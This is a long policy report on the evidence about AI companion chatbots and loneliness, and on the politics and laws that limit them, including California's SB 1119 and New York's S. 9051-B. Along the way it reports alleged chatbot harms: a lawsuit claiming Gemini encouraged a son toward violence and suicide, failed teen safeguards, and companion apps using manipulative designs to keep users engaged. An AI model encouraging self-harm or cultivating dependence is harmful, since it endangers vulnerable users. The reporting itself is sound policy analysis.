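A single survey can't show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people use chatbots. Following the same people over time helps a little. In *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article for the maker of a well-being app, Moen (2026) describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. People who used social chatbots more became lonelier, and people who were lonelier went on to use them more, so both explanations may be right.

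Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had kept up intense use reported lower well-being, and the difference was mostly associated with spending less time with other people in person. The links were weak. Users whose initial use was one standard deviation more intense had well-being only about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later through their continued use. Almost two-thirds of the original group dropped out. Because the follow-up survey measured time with people and well-being at the same time, it can't rule out that unhappy users had stopped going out and chatted more as a result.

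Users' own posts give more detail but come from a less typical sample. For *Frictionless Love* (2026), Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities and extracted 8,207 descriptions of people interacting with AI companions. They sorted the chatbots into ten roles, such as soulmate, coach and philosopher, and searched the text for six signs of addiction, including withdrawal and failed attempts to quit.

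Chatbots in romantic roles were mostly associated with managing moods (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to daily life, such as damaged relationships, was more common with chatbots in the roles of coach (25%) and guardian (19%). People whose lives are already in trouble may be more likely to look for a coach.

Agarwal and colleagues inferred all of this from posts, without diagnosing anyone. People who post about their AI boyfriend are probably not typical users. The researchers kept only popular posts from the 1.5-million-member Character.AI forum, and this may favor dramatic stories. Even so, they counted slightly more benefits (11,245) than harms (10,852). *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), which also drew on Reddit, found a similar mixture of emotional support, over-reliance and social withdrawal.

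### What testers find in the apps

Rauh and colleagues tested five of the most popular companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi). One researcher followed a script, from signing up to cancelling a subscription, while others noted what the app did at each step. All five apps contained substantial "dark patterns", designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. These included 87 cases of misleading, hidden or delayed information. HiWaifu shows a pop-up suggesting similar characters whenever the user closes a chat, and Linky includes slot-machine games.

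General assistants have done badly in tests too. In October 2026 Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, found that it failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A few days later Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that alerts meant to warn parents had not worked.

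An audit can show what a product does when a tester uses it, but not how often ordinary users encounter the same behavior or whether it harms them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) traces how such designs might hurt people, for instance by leaving users with no natural way to end a relationship, but it presents these links as untested hypotheses. An audit may still be all a legislator needs, because a rule against pop-ups that draw users back into a chat doesn't require proof that the pop-ups made anyone ill.

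### What the trials found

A randomized trial can show cause, because chance decides who gets which treatment. Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, modified an openly available model, Llama 3.1, to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Each participant talked to one version every weekday.

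Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using it. Two other trials tested companion chatbots. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a University of British Columbia experiment in which new students texted a companion chatbot, texted another student or wrote a sentence a day in a journal. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) compared people who had daily companion sessions for a week with a control group.

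| Trial | People and length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, four weeks | Voice users were less lonely than text users by 0.03 to 0.04, on a scale from 1 to 4 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 people, four weeks | Warm and cold versions had the same effect on emotional health, but warm ones left users about 6 points sadder (out of 100) when chats ended |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 people, two weeks | People who gave up AI became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations |
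| University of British Columbia | Nearly 300 students, two weeks | Only texting another student reduced loneliness |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | One week | Companion users were clearly less lonely than the control group on four days out of seven |

The MIT and OpenAI trial is often cited for a different finding, that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the trial didn't randomize how long people chatted, so lonely people may have chosen to chat longer. It also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, and Fang and colleagues admit that holidays or the season could explain it. The average participant used ChatGPT for just over five minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

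Kirk and colleagues come closest to testing what makes companion chatbots different. People at first found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4, even as their attachment kept growing. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers compare to the early stages of dependence. One extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. The effect is fairly common but mild, since wanting a chatbot you no longer enjoy is far from an illness. A month of conversations didn't measurably harm or help participants' mental health overall.

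Zhao and colleagues have the best evidence on ordinary use of assistants. Productivity was the main use of ChatGPT for 84% of their participants. The software blocked more than thirty AI assistants, and some people in the two-week group wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked ChatGPT. The group also saw more people in person, without working any less. An effect of 0.10 standard deviations would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. That effect is about as large as the gain in well-being that adults reported after four weeks without Facebook.

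There are reasons for caution. Participants knew that they had given up AI and may have expected to feel better. They had also agreed to do it for $40 a week, an offer that probably put off the people most attached to ChatGPT. Giving up AI didn't improve their mood or broader well-being. Two weeks later the difference in loneliness was slightly larger, but almost 30% of participants had dropped out by then. The ChatGPT records that some participants shared also showed no clear difference in use between the groups, so it is hard to see what would have kept the effect going.

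The evidence of benefit is just as mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reviews experiments in which a companion eased loneliness more than watching YouTube, journaling or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The British Columbia students benefited no more from a companion than from a journal. But the students paired with a human had briefly met that person face to face first, which gave the human an advantage, as the same review notes about a similar study. In the week-long trial, the control group's loneliness also fell, so only part of the improvement came from the chatbot.

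The review also mentions a six-week study in which college students who received a wellness-oriented companion did better than those who didn't. Some of this research comes from people with a stake in the result. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a well-being app called Flourish at several institutions. Two of these researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third owns shares in it.

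None of these trials could detect an effect on suicide. About 0.9% of American adults attempt suicide in a year. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial would need to follow roughly 350,000 people for a year to detect a 10% rise in that rate, and far more to detect a similar rise in suicide deaths. The participants were also mostly adults, with an average age of 40 in the MIT and OpenAI trial, while most of the new laws are about children.

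### Are companion apps worse than general assistants?

Many legislators assume that companion apps are more dangerous than assistants. The audits support this view, since they found that companion apps use manipulative designs to keep people paying and chatting. So does the finding that a warmer chatbot creates more attachment with no lasting benefit. But the year-long evidence against companions is only correlational, and in short experiments companions comfort people better than assistants do.

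The evidence on assistants is stronger, but it concerns a smaller harm, which is that people talk to each other a little less. Assistants were also involved in some of the worst individual cases, including Rottenberg's, though this may be more because they are popular than because of how they are designed. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 68% of the British adults who had used AI for company or emotional support had used general-purpose chatbots, and only 5% had used products built for companionship.

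The two products are also growing more alike. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. In their trial, participants grew most attached to a moderately warm chatbot, and the typical 2025 model was already more than halfway from neutral to that level of warmth.

### How does this compare with the early evidence on smoking?

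| | Cigarettes, 1950 | Cigarettes, 1964 | Chatbots, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Interviews with hospital patients | A review of more than 7,000 articles | Individual cases, surveys and short trials |
| Size of the effect | Odds of lung cancer about 14 times higher for male smokers | Risk nine to ten times higher for male smokers | About 0.10 standard deviations of loneliness, with no estimate for suicide |
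| Delay before harm | Decades | Decades | Months in the reported crises, otherwise unknown |
| Who holds the data | Hospitals and researchers | Researchers and public death registers | Mostly the companies |

The 1950 figure is a calculation from Doll and Hill's numbers. It is rough, because they found only two non-smokers among the men with lung cancer, but no plausible error could make it small. The link stood out because lung cancer is rare in people who don't smoke. As in the dispute over social media, the suspected harms here, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, are common and have many causes, so a chatbot could raise the risk by a fifth without anyone noticing.

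Researchers can pay volunteers to use a chatbot, or to stop, for a month, whereas they could not make people smoke for thirty years. If the harm appears within months, as it did in the reported deaths, good studies could detect it far sooner than scientists found that smoking causes lung cancer. If the harm is that children who grow up with chatbots make fewer friends, detecting it may take as long as it did for smoking. ChatGPT is only four years old, and the longest studies cited here lasted about a year.

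Chatbots also change faster than the research on them. OpenAI estimated that its 2025 update cut unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. The MIT and OpenAI trial used GPT-4o and Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1, both released in 2024, so their results may overstate or understate the harm from the chatbots people use now.

The biggest difference from tobacco is probably access to data. Cigarette companies hid what they knew about nicotine, but they couldn't stop Doll and Hill from interviewing patients and counting deaths. Chatbot companies hold the conversations. A small team at OpenAI reviews disturbing chats and can't keep up with them, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. When OpenAI published its estimates in 2025, the newsletter Platformer hoped for new figures within a year to see whether the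 changes had worked.

Academics have been slow as well. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched 18,000 papers from the main AI conferences of 2025 and found ten on threats to mental health or thinking skills, though psychologists mostly publish elsewhere. A chatbot version of the 1950 smoking studies would compare the chat histories of several hundred people who died by suicide with those of similar people who didn't. Doll and Hill needed only willing patients to interview, but this study would need the companies or the families of the dead to hand over the chats.

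## Who would fight for and against limits on chatbots?

Legislators are listening to people with something at stake rather than waiting for researchers to settle how much harm chatbots do, which may take years. Bereaved parents, child-safety groups and state attorneys general want limits. Most of the AI industry and the White House want few limits, or at least want the federal government rather than the states to set them. The two sides overlap more than they did over guns, because some AI companies pay for campaigns in favor of regulation and others push their own versions of the rules.

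### Parents, churches and attorneys general

On 30 April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted unanimously for the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the vote, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office. Like Candace Lightner, who campaigned against drunk driving, these parents are hard for politicians to oppose in public. California's Senate passed SB 1119, a bill on children's use of companion chatbots, 39 to 0. Still, votes like these may not lead to a law. The Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate by a similarly lopsided margin and went no further.

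A broad coalition supports limits on chatbots. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the California Catholic Conference and the Los Angeles school district among the bill's supporters. A teachers' union wanted the bill to also forbid chatbots from simulating friendship with children. Conservative family groups want tough rules too. The Institute for Family Studies polled 2,000 Americans with YouGov and found that about 90% backed families' right to sue AI companies. Oakland Privacy was the only group in the committee's analysis that asked for the bill to protect adults as well.

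The attorneys general matter most, because they can sue. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies, including Character.AI, Google, Apple and Anthropic, to ask for independent audits and a way to recall dangerous chatbots. The requests were the same for companion apps and general assistants. The tobacco and Meta settlements show that attorneys general can win money and new limits even when Congress does not act.

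Therapists have more mixed motives. The American Psychological Association has urged the Federal Trade Commission to investigate chatbots that pose as therapists, and the Illinois social workers' association supported a 2025 state law against AI therapy. Their warnings may well be right, but free chatbots that are available at any hour also compete with them for clients.

The main objection from outside the industry concerns privacy and speech. EFF, a digital civil liberties group, argues that the GUARD Act would leave companies to choose between censoring whole topics, blocking everyone under 18 and running intrusive identity checks. Ambrose (2026), writing for a technology think tank in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes blanket bans and prefers parental controls and narrow safeguards. She also warns that the nearly 100 state bills could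 leave companies with conflicting rules.

### Money in the midterms

AI companies and their investors have plenty of money to spend on politics. They spend much of it through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, as Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

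The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife have also given large sums. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its support from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic's chief executive gave the network $1 million. The company has given millions more to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that none of it is spent on elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

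The networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written an AI safety law and sponsored the Assembly version of New York's chatbot law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Leading the Future's spending may have helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

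After that the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent the most on such a race in South Carolina, where it put $4.8 million behind a Republican Senate candidate whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost. The same night, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The election was a poor test of the money's influence because Democrats did well everywhere, and most Republicans backed by either network lost. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

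The gun lobby's strength came from voters who would choose a candidate based on guns alone. AI companies have far more money and customers than the National Rifle Association ever had, but nobody has yet found a bloc of Americans who vote to protect their access to chatbots.

### The rules that companies want

Companies have had more success shaping the wording of bills than influencing elections. In early 2026, legislators in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho introduced chatbot bills closely modeled on one Oregon had just passed. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that the new bills were weaker than Oregon's in similar ways. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could let Google and Meta avoid the rules. The bills limited who could sue, and some applied the rules for children only when a company knew for certain that a user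 was a minor.

Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about whether it had shaped the exemptions. Similar wording in six states suggests that somebody coordinated the bills, but it doesn't prove that Google wrote them. An industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI still objected to part of the Hawaii bill, arguing that the rules for children could force companies to check everyone's age.

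Google asks for a federal law that would make chatbots state that they are not sentient, ban game-like rewards for minors and require a standard response to questions about self-harm. These are real limits, but they would cost Google little because it doesn't sell virtual girlfriends.

In 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a California bill sponsored by Common Sense Media. A few months later, the group joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure with age assurance, risk assessments and audits. Other child-safety groups attacked the measure in an open letter, and one of them, Children Now, described it as full of loopholes. OpenAI and Common Sense Media put the measure on hold. Legislators then used its framework as a starting point for SB 1119 and a parallel bill, AB 2023.

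Common Sense Media supported SB 1119 when an Assembly committee considered it in July 2026. OpenAI was not listed as a supporter or an opponent. Most of the opponents were trade associations, and nearly all of them said they would accept the bill with changes. TechNet, one of the largest, complained that the bill's two-hour daily limit would apply to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for school work.

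### Bootleggers, Baptists and bargaining

In Yandle's account, rules last when they have both moral supporters and supporters who profit from them. Chatbot limits have many moral supporters and a few who stand to profit, of whom therapists are the clearest example. California's accountants are another example. They told the committee that auditing AI already fell within their profession and asked for an exemption from the bill's new rules for auditors. Big AI companies could also gain from costly audits. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, opposed SB 1119 partly because audits would cost small companies proportionally more.

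Google's behavior fits the theory less well. A bootlegger wants bars closed on Sunday because he sells the alternative, but companion apps take little business from Google. Exempting chatbots inside larger services protects Google from the rules without hurting its rivals much. The moral campaigners also differ from those in Yandle's story. His Baptists can ignore the bootleggers because both want the same law, while child-safety groups have fought the versions that companies prefer.

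Bargaining explains the companies' behavior better. AB 1064 came close to becoming law, and OpenAI then partnered with the bill's sponsor. Altria made a similar choice when it backed the 2009 tobacco act. Zhihao Yu's model of the tobacco industry predicts this behavior. If that is right, the companies will support limits only as long as they face the threat of something worse.

### The White House and the states

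The Trump administration sees AI as a race with China and state laws as a handicap. In August 2025 OpenAI, Meta and Google were lobbying the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). In April 2026 Axios' *Scoop: White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026) reported that White House officials had urged Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI bills.

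Child safety is the weak point in the push to override state AI laws. When the administration and its allies in Congress revived the plan in June, a spokesperson said it was not a "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety", according to Axios' *Scoop: White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026). The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, described a rumored deal in which Congress would pass several online safety bills and, in return, bar states from regulating the same subjects. Child-safety groups wanted the deal to include the GUARD Act as well.

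They are also wary of trading state laws for a federal one. The National Parents Union's *NPU POLL* (2026) criticized a House bill, the KIDS Act, because it would override stronger state laws and exempt companies whose chatbots are "incidental" to their main service. The state bills contain a very similar exemption. Common Sense Media's chief advocacy officer told Axios' *AI+ Government* that a weak federal law that also blocked state laws was a nonstarter.

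The argument about China protects companion apps much less than it protects assistants. A president can claim that the country needs the best general-purpose AI, but it would be odd to claim that it needs the best AI companions.

### What happened to Character.AI

Investors led by Andreessen Horowitz valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, and Google hired its founders the following year. Families sued Character.AI over children's deaths and injuries. The company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in late 2025 and settled several of the lawsuits in January 2026. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Besides the lawsuits, it faced the expense of running large models for millions of people, who mostly paid nothing.

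The winning bid at auction was just over $32 million for the app, the brand and the models, and Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Only $24.7 million of the winning bid is cash, and a court still has to approve the sale, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Andreessen and Horowitz's two donations to Leading the Future total $18 million more than the winning bid.

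The defendants in lawsuits over general assistants are much richer. In March 2026 a father sued Google, alleging that Gemini had encouraged his son to plan a mass attack and then to kill himself (Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026)). Google's parent company took in more than $400 billion in 2025. General assistants have over a billion users in total, and their makers can afford to fight a case for years, as cigarette companies did.

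But a small, exposed company isn't necessarily easy to regulate. The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed on 13 November 2026, and a three-week-old company has less reputation to lose than Google does. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge made it name an investment firm, Octave Advisors, as Dupré reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). Character.AI says the new owner will uphold its safety standards and that the accounts and data of under-18s won't be part of the sale.

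Large companies also make companion chatbots. The Institute for Family Studies points to the flirtatious anime character that Elon Musk's company added to its chatbot, Grok, and to internal Meta rules that had permitted romantic talk with minors. Those companies could defend companion chatbots, but they could also drop them at little cost. Meta makes its money from advertising, whereas Character.AI had nothing else to sell.

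### Attached users

People who love a particular chatbot have protested loudly, though mostly against companies. In February 2023, days after Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, the app stopped its chatbots from having erotic conversations. Users wrote that their partners had become cold strangers, and moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide helplines. Within weeks the company restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

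OpenAI had a similar experience in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o, a model known for its warmth, with GPT-5. After protests, it restored the old model to paying customers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, despite more protests. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which is 800,000 people out of 800 million.

Many more people have a milder attachment. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet use AI for emotional or social purposes. The share was 36% among people under 30 and 14% among those 65 and over, who vote far more reliably. Pew found only 4% using chatbots for companionship because its definition is much narrower. In a YouGov (2026) survey, one in five adults under 30 said they had had an ongoing friendship with a chatbot, but the whole sample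 was 1,126 adults, so that figure could easily be off by five points.

These users could organize to defend chatbots, but they would have little reason to unless a rule affected adults. A ban for minors would only require them to pass an age check. Congress faced little resistance to the drinking age of 21 for the same reason.

Employers and schools have even less reason to oppose limits. SB 1119 exempted chatbots that employers provide only to staff and those that colleges provide only for teaching. The Los Angeles school district and Alameda County's education office supported the bill.

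### What voters want for children and for adults

Americans clearly favor limits for minors, and are less sure about limits for everybody:

| Question | Who answered | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Should minors need a parent's permission to use a chatbot? | 1,511 parents | 79% |
| Should the law keep under-16s from romantic or erotic chatbots? | Over 2,000 voters | 82% |
| Is it unacceptable for companies to offer romantic or erotic chatbots at all? | The same voters | 61% |

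The first figure comes from the National Parents Union and the others from Americans for Responsible Innovation. Both groups campaign for tighter rules, so they had reason to ask questions that would produce high numbers. However, parents' support hardly differed by party, at 80% among Republican-leaning parents and 81% among Democratic-leaning ones.

The 61% does not measure support for a ban, because a person can find a product unacceptable and still think adults should be free to buy it, as many people do with pornography. Change Research (2026) asked 2,006 voters about limits on pornography and social media, first for minors and then for everyone, and support for each limit fell substantially when it covered all ages. Opinion on chatbots would probably follow the same pattern. Nearly all of these poll questions also concern romance or children, so they are weak evidence of whether voters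 would accept limits on an adult who talks to ChatGPT about a divorce.

### No treasury to defend them

Chatbots carry no special tax like the ones on cigarettes, beer and betting. Legislators have only begun to consider taxing related products. In 2025 a Minnesota Senate committee heard a bill that would have made the state the first to tax social media apps, according to LexisNexis. California's budget depends on income tax from technology workers and investors, which gives the state a reason to want AI companies to prosper but no reason to care how many hours people spend with a companion chatbot.

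Dozens of state attorneys general went to court in 2003 to help Philip Morris avoid bankruptcy, but when Character.AI went bankrupt in 2026, 42 attorneys general went to court to block its sale.

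## What limits have governments already put on chatbots, and can they be enforced?

Until 2025 no American state had a law specifically for companion chatbots. In 2026, legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 bills on chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). California and New York have gone furthest, but neither bans any chatbot for adults.

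### Notices and crisis protocols

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, is the mildest of the major laws. If a reasonable person could mistake a chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it isn't one. The company also may not let the chatbot talk to anyone, including adults, unless it has a protocol for keeping the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or crisis text line. New York has had a similar law since November 2025.

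This notice protects companies from lawsuits much less than the cigarette warning labels did, because the California Legislature wrote into SB 243 that the law doesn't relieve a company of any duty under other laws. A company that follows its protocol can still lose a lawsuit over a dangerous design.

From July 2027, SB 243 will also require each company to report every year how many times it referred users to crisis services, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from the reports. The counts won't show how many of those users came to harm, and a company that is better at spotting suicidal users will look worse because it will report more referrals. But for now the public depends on what companies choose to release, such as OpenAI's October 2025 estimate.

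### Time limits and parental controls

Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in 2025, writing that California could not prepare young people for AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether" (California Legislature). He promised to work on another bill the next year, and he signed that bill, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026 (CalMatters, 2026). Its short title is Adam's Law, after the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI.

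Most of SB 1119 takes effect on 1 July 2027. By default, a company that lets under-18s use a companion chatbot must then turn off its push notifications and its long-term memory of conversations, and limit these users to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, so they stay in place for a teenager whose parents never link an account. Meta also accepted a two-hour limit in its settlement. SB 1119's daily limit applies to all of one company's chatbots together, but a child who reaches it on ChatGPT can still open Gemini.

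The rule on alerting parents doesn't always require a company to alert them when it decides that a child is about to attempt suicide or self-harm. The company must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline, or do both. If it learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of its chatbot conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records would help a family in court, and researchers would need them to compare the chat histories of people who died by suicide with those of people who didn't.

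Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a chatbot and, by 2029, pay for an outside audit. But until 2032, companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from the audit. Google is too large to qualify, but the new owner of Character.AI almost certainly does. The exemption addresses startups' complaint about cost, but it also covers nearly every company that specializes in companion apps, including makers of the kind in which Rauh and colleagues found dozens of manipulative designs.

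Legislators softened the bill before passing it. The earlier versions on CalMatters' page included a general duty to ensure that chatbots posed no unreasonable risk to minors, and let families seek punitive damages. The final law has neither. A child can sue for actual damages, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A company that negligently left the time limit off for 100,000 children could owe up to $500 million.

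SB 1119 also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It deletes the parts of SB 243 that protect users whom a company knows to be minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break and measures against sexually explicit images. Under California's normal schedule, the deletion would take effect on 1 January 2027, but the new protections don't start until July. Read literally, the two laws leave children with fewer protections in the first half of 2027 than in 2026.

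### Rules about particular features

New York's S. 9051-B, in force from 1 January 2027, forbids twelve features for minors, and SB 1119 has its own list of fourteen behaviors. The lists overlap a good deal, and both cover encouraging self-harm, sexual material, secrecy and pretending to have feelings. New York's rules are usually stricter:

| Chatbot's behavior toward a minor | California | New York |
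|---|---|---|
| Praise | No excessive praise or flattery out of proportion to the context | No flattery or sycophancy |
| Memory | Off unless a parent turns it on | No use of personal matters from earlier sessions or more than 12 hours before |
| Feelings | No encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support | No unprompted questions about the child's emotions |
| What the company must do | Take reasonable measures to prevent the behavior | Not provide the feature |
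| Who can sue | Public prosecutors and harmed children | The attorney general |

The fourth row probably matters most. Chatbots generate a new answer each time, so no company can guarantee that its chatbot will never flatter a 15-year-old. In California, a company that has trained and tested its chatbot carefully can argue that it took reasonable measures. The New York State Senate's ban includes no such defense, so New York companies will depend more on the attorney general's restraint.

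New York's wording is also vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that the law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Telling a student that she has asked a good question might count as flattery. If a boy doing homework mentions that he hasn't slept for days, a chatbot that asks how he is feeling might break the rule on unprompted questions, although many parents would want it to ask. The attorney general can write regulations to settle cases like these or to forbid more features.

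### Bans for minors

The GUARD Act, which the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee approved in April 2026, would go beyond regulating features and bar minors from AI companions altogether. The version Congress published in May would require companies to freeze every existing companion account on the day the law took effect, until they had checked that its owner was an adult. Companies would also have to check new users and repeat the checks periodically.

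The committee narrowed the bill's age-check requirement from all AI chatbots to companion chatbots only, but it raised the maximum criminal fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per offense. The fines would apply to companies that offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or pushes them toward suicide or violence.

### Which general assistants fall under the laws?

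A law on "companions" could miss the chatbots that most people use. Technology companies have tried to write exemptions for some of their key products into state bills, as McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported. The definitions in the main laws and bills differ, but none of them clearly leaves out ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini:

| Law or bill | What makes a chatbot a companion | General assistant | Tool that can discuss only coding |
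|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 and SB 1119 | It can meet a user's social needs | Almost certainly included | Exempt |
| New York, S. 9051-B | It converses and adapts its answers | Included | Exempt |
| GUARD Act | It behaves like a friend, partner or character | Included if it behaves that way | Exempt |

California's SB 243 applies to chatbots based on what they can do, so the law firm ZwillGen (2025) concluded that many general-purpose language models would fall under it. An assistant that remembers its user and chats warmly about a bad day at school can meet a social need, even if its maker sells it for spreadsheet work.

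The GUARD Act defines AI companions by how they behave, which makes it harder to apply. A chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction, and must also either show lasting affection or engage in conversations in which the user makes "emotional disclosures". ChatGPT could fit that description when a teenager tells it about a breakup, but not when she asks it about algebra. OpenAI would then have to keep minors off ChatGPT, or make it respond so coldly to their problems that it no longer counted as a companion. A cold response isn't obviously safer for a teenager who has told nobody else about her problem.

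### What has Congress passed?

Congress had enacted none of its chatbot bills by mid-November 2026, so the only American laws written for chatbots are state laws.

The House came closest on 29 June, when it passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 votes to 117. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) and an accompanying summary, the bill would require chatbot companies to tell users that they are talking to AI if the companies know, or should know, that the users are minors. Companies would also have to offer a crisis hotline in response to prompts about suicide and have "reasonable policies" on dangers such as sexual exploitation, gambling and drugs. That is close to what California already requires under SB 243, and much less than New York will require in January.

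On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own package, which would require companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to create "family accounts" through which parents could manage a child's use of chatbots (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). Rules like this also have critics outside the industry. Mullin (2026), a policy analyst at EFF, objects to another Senate proposal in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

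The two chambers disagree mostly about social media. The Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act would give platforms a legal duty to prevent harms to minors, including depression and eating disorders. The House bill would require only reasonable policies on a shorter list of harms, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who sponsors the Senate version, considers the duty non-negotiable, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). The chatbot rules are in the same legislative packages, so they are being delayed by a dispute that has little to do with them.

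Preemption is the other obstacle. The House committee's original bill would have overridden more state laws, which was one of the National Parents Union's complaints. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that a June compromise made the bill a minimum standard, and that its Democratic negotiator, Frank Pallone, said the wording was meant to let states pass and enforce stronger laws. The law firm Pillsbury warned companies not to assume that the bill would create a single national standard. Senator Maria Cantwell still feared that the bill would help social media companies get lawsuits against them thrown out.

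The White House wants federal law to override state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The order said his proposed national law should leave state child safety laws alone, but it is unclear whether that exception would cover a rule that also applies to adults, such as SB 243's crisis protocol. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for federal age verification, the Kids Online Safety Act, and a law against unauthorized digital copies of people's voices and faces.

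Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that senators hoped to pass some child safety measures with the annual defense bill. The measure they had added to it would let victims of online sexual exploitation sue platforms, but it doesn't set rules for companion chatbots. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

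### Other countries

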